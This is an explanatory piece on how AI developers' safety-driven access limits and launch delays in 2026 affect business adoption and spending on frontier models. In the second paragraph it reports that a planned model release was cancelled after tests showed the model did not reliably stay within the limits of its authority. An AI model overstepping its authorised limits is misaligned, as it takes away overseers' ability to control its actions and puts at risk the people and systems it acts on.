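In 2026 developers began to restrict access to their strongest models, which limited how many customers could adopt them. They did so for safety reasons, especially the risk of cyberattacks. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users to follow over the next few days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

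OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority during tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for a successor to the September model.

Delaying a model's launch by a few weeks barely affects how many firms use AI, since most haven't adopted the models already on sale. It has a larger effect on how many copies customers pay for, because the heaviest users buy the most capable models. Four lines of top models from OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 69.5% of AI spending in Ramp's data in October. Restrictions on particular uses can last longer than a launch delay. A security company that wants agents to look for weaknesses in its clients'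 systems may have to use an older or open model, or leave the work to people.

Developers can use a model themselves while withholding it from customers. Jarred Sumner rewrote Bun with a model that Anthropic's customers could not yet buy. Surveys of customers therefore miss some of the most advanced use of AI. If Aschenbrenner is right about a sudden jump, developers' staff would probably see it first, and other businesses would have to wait until developers considered the model safe to sell.
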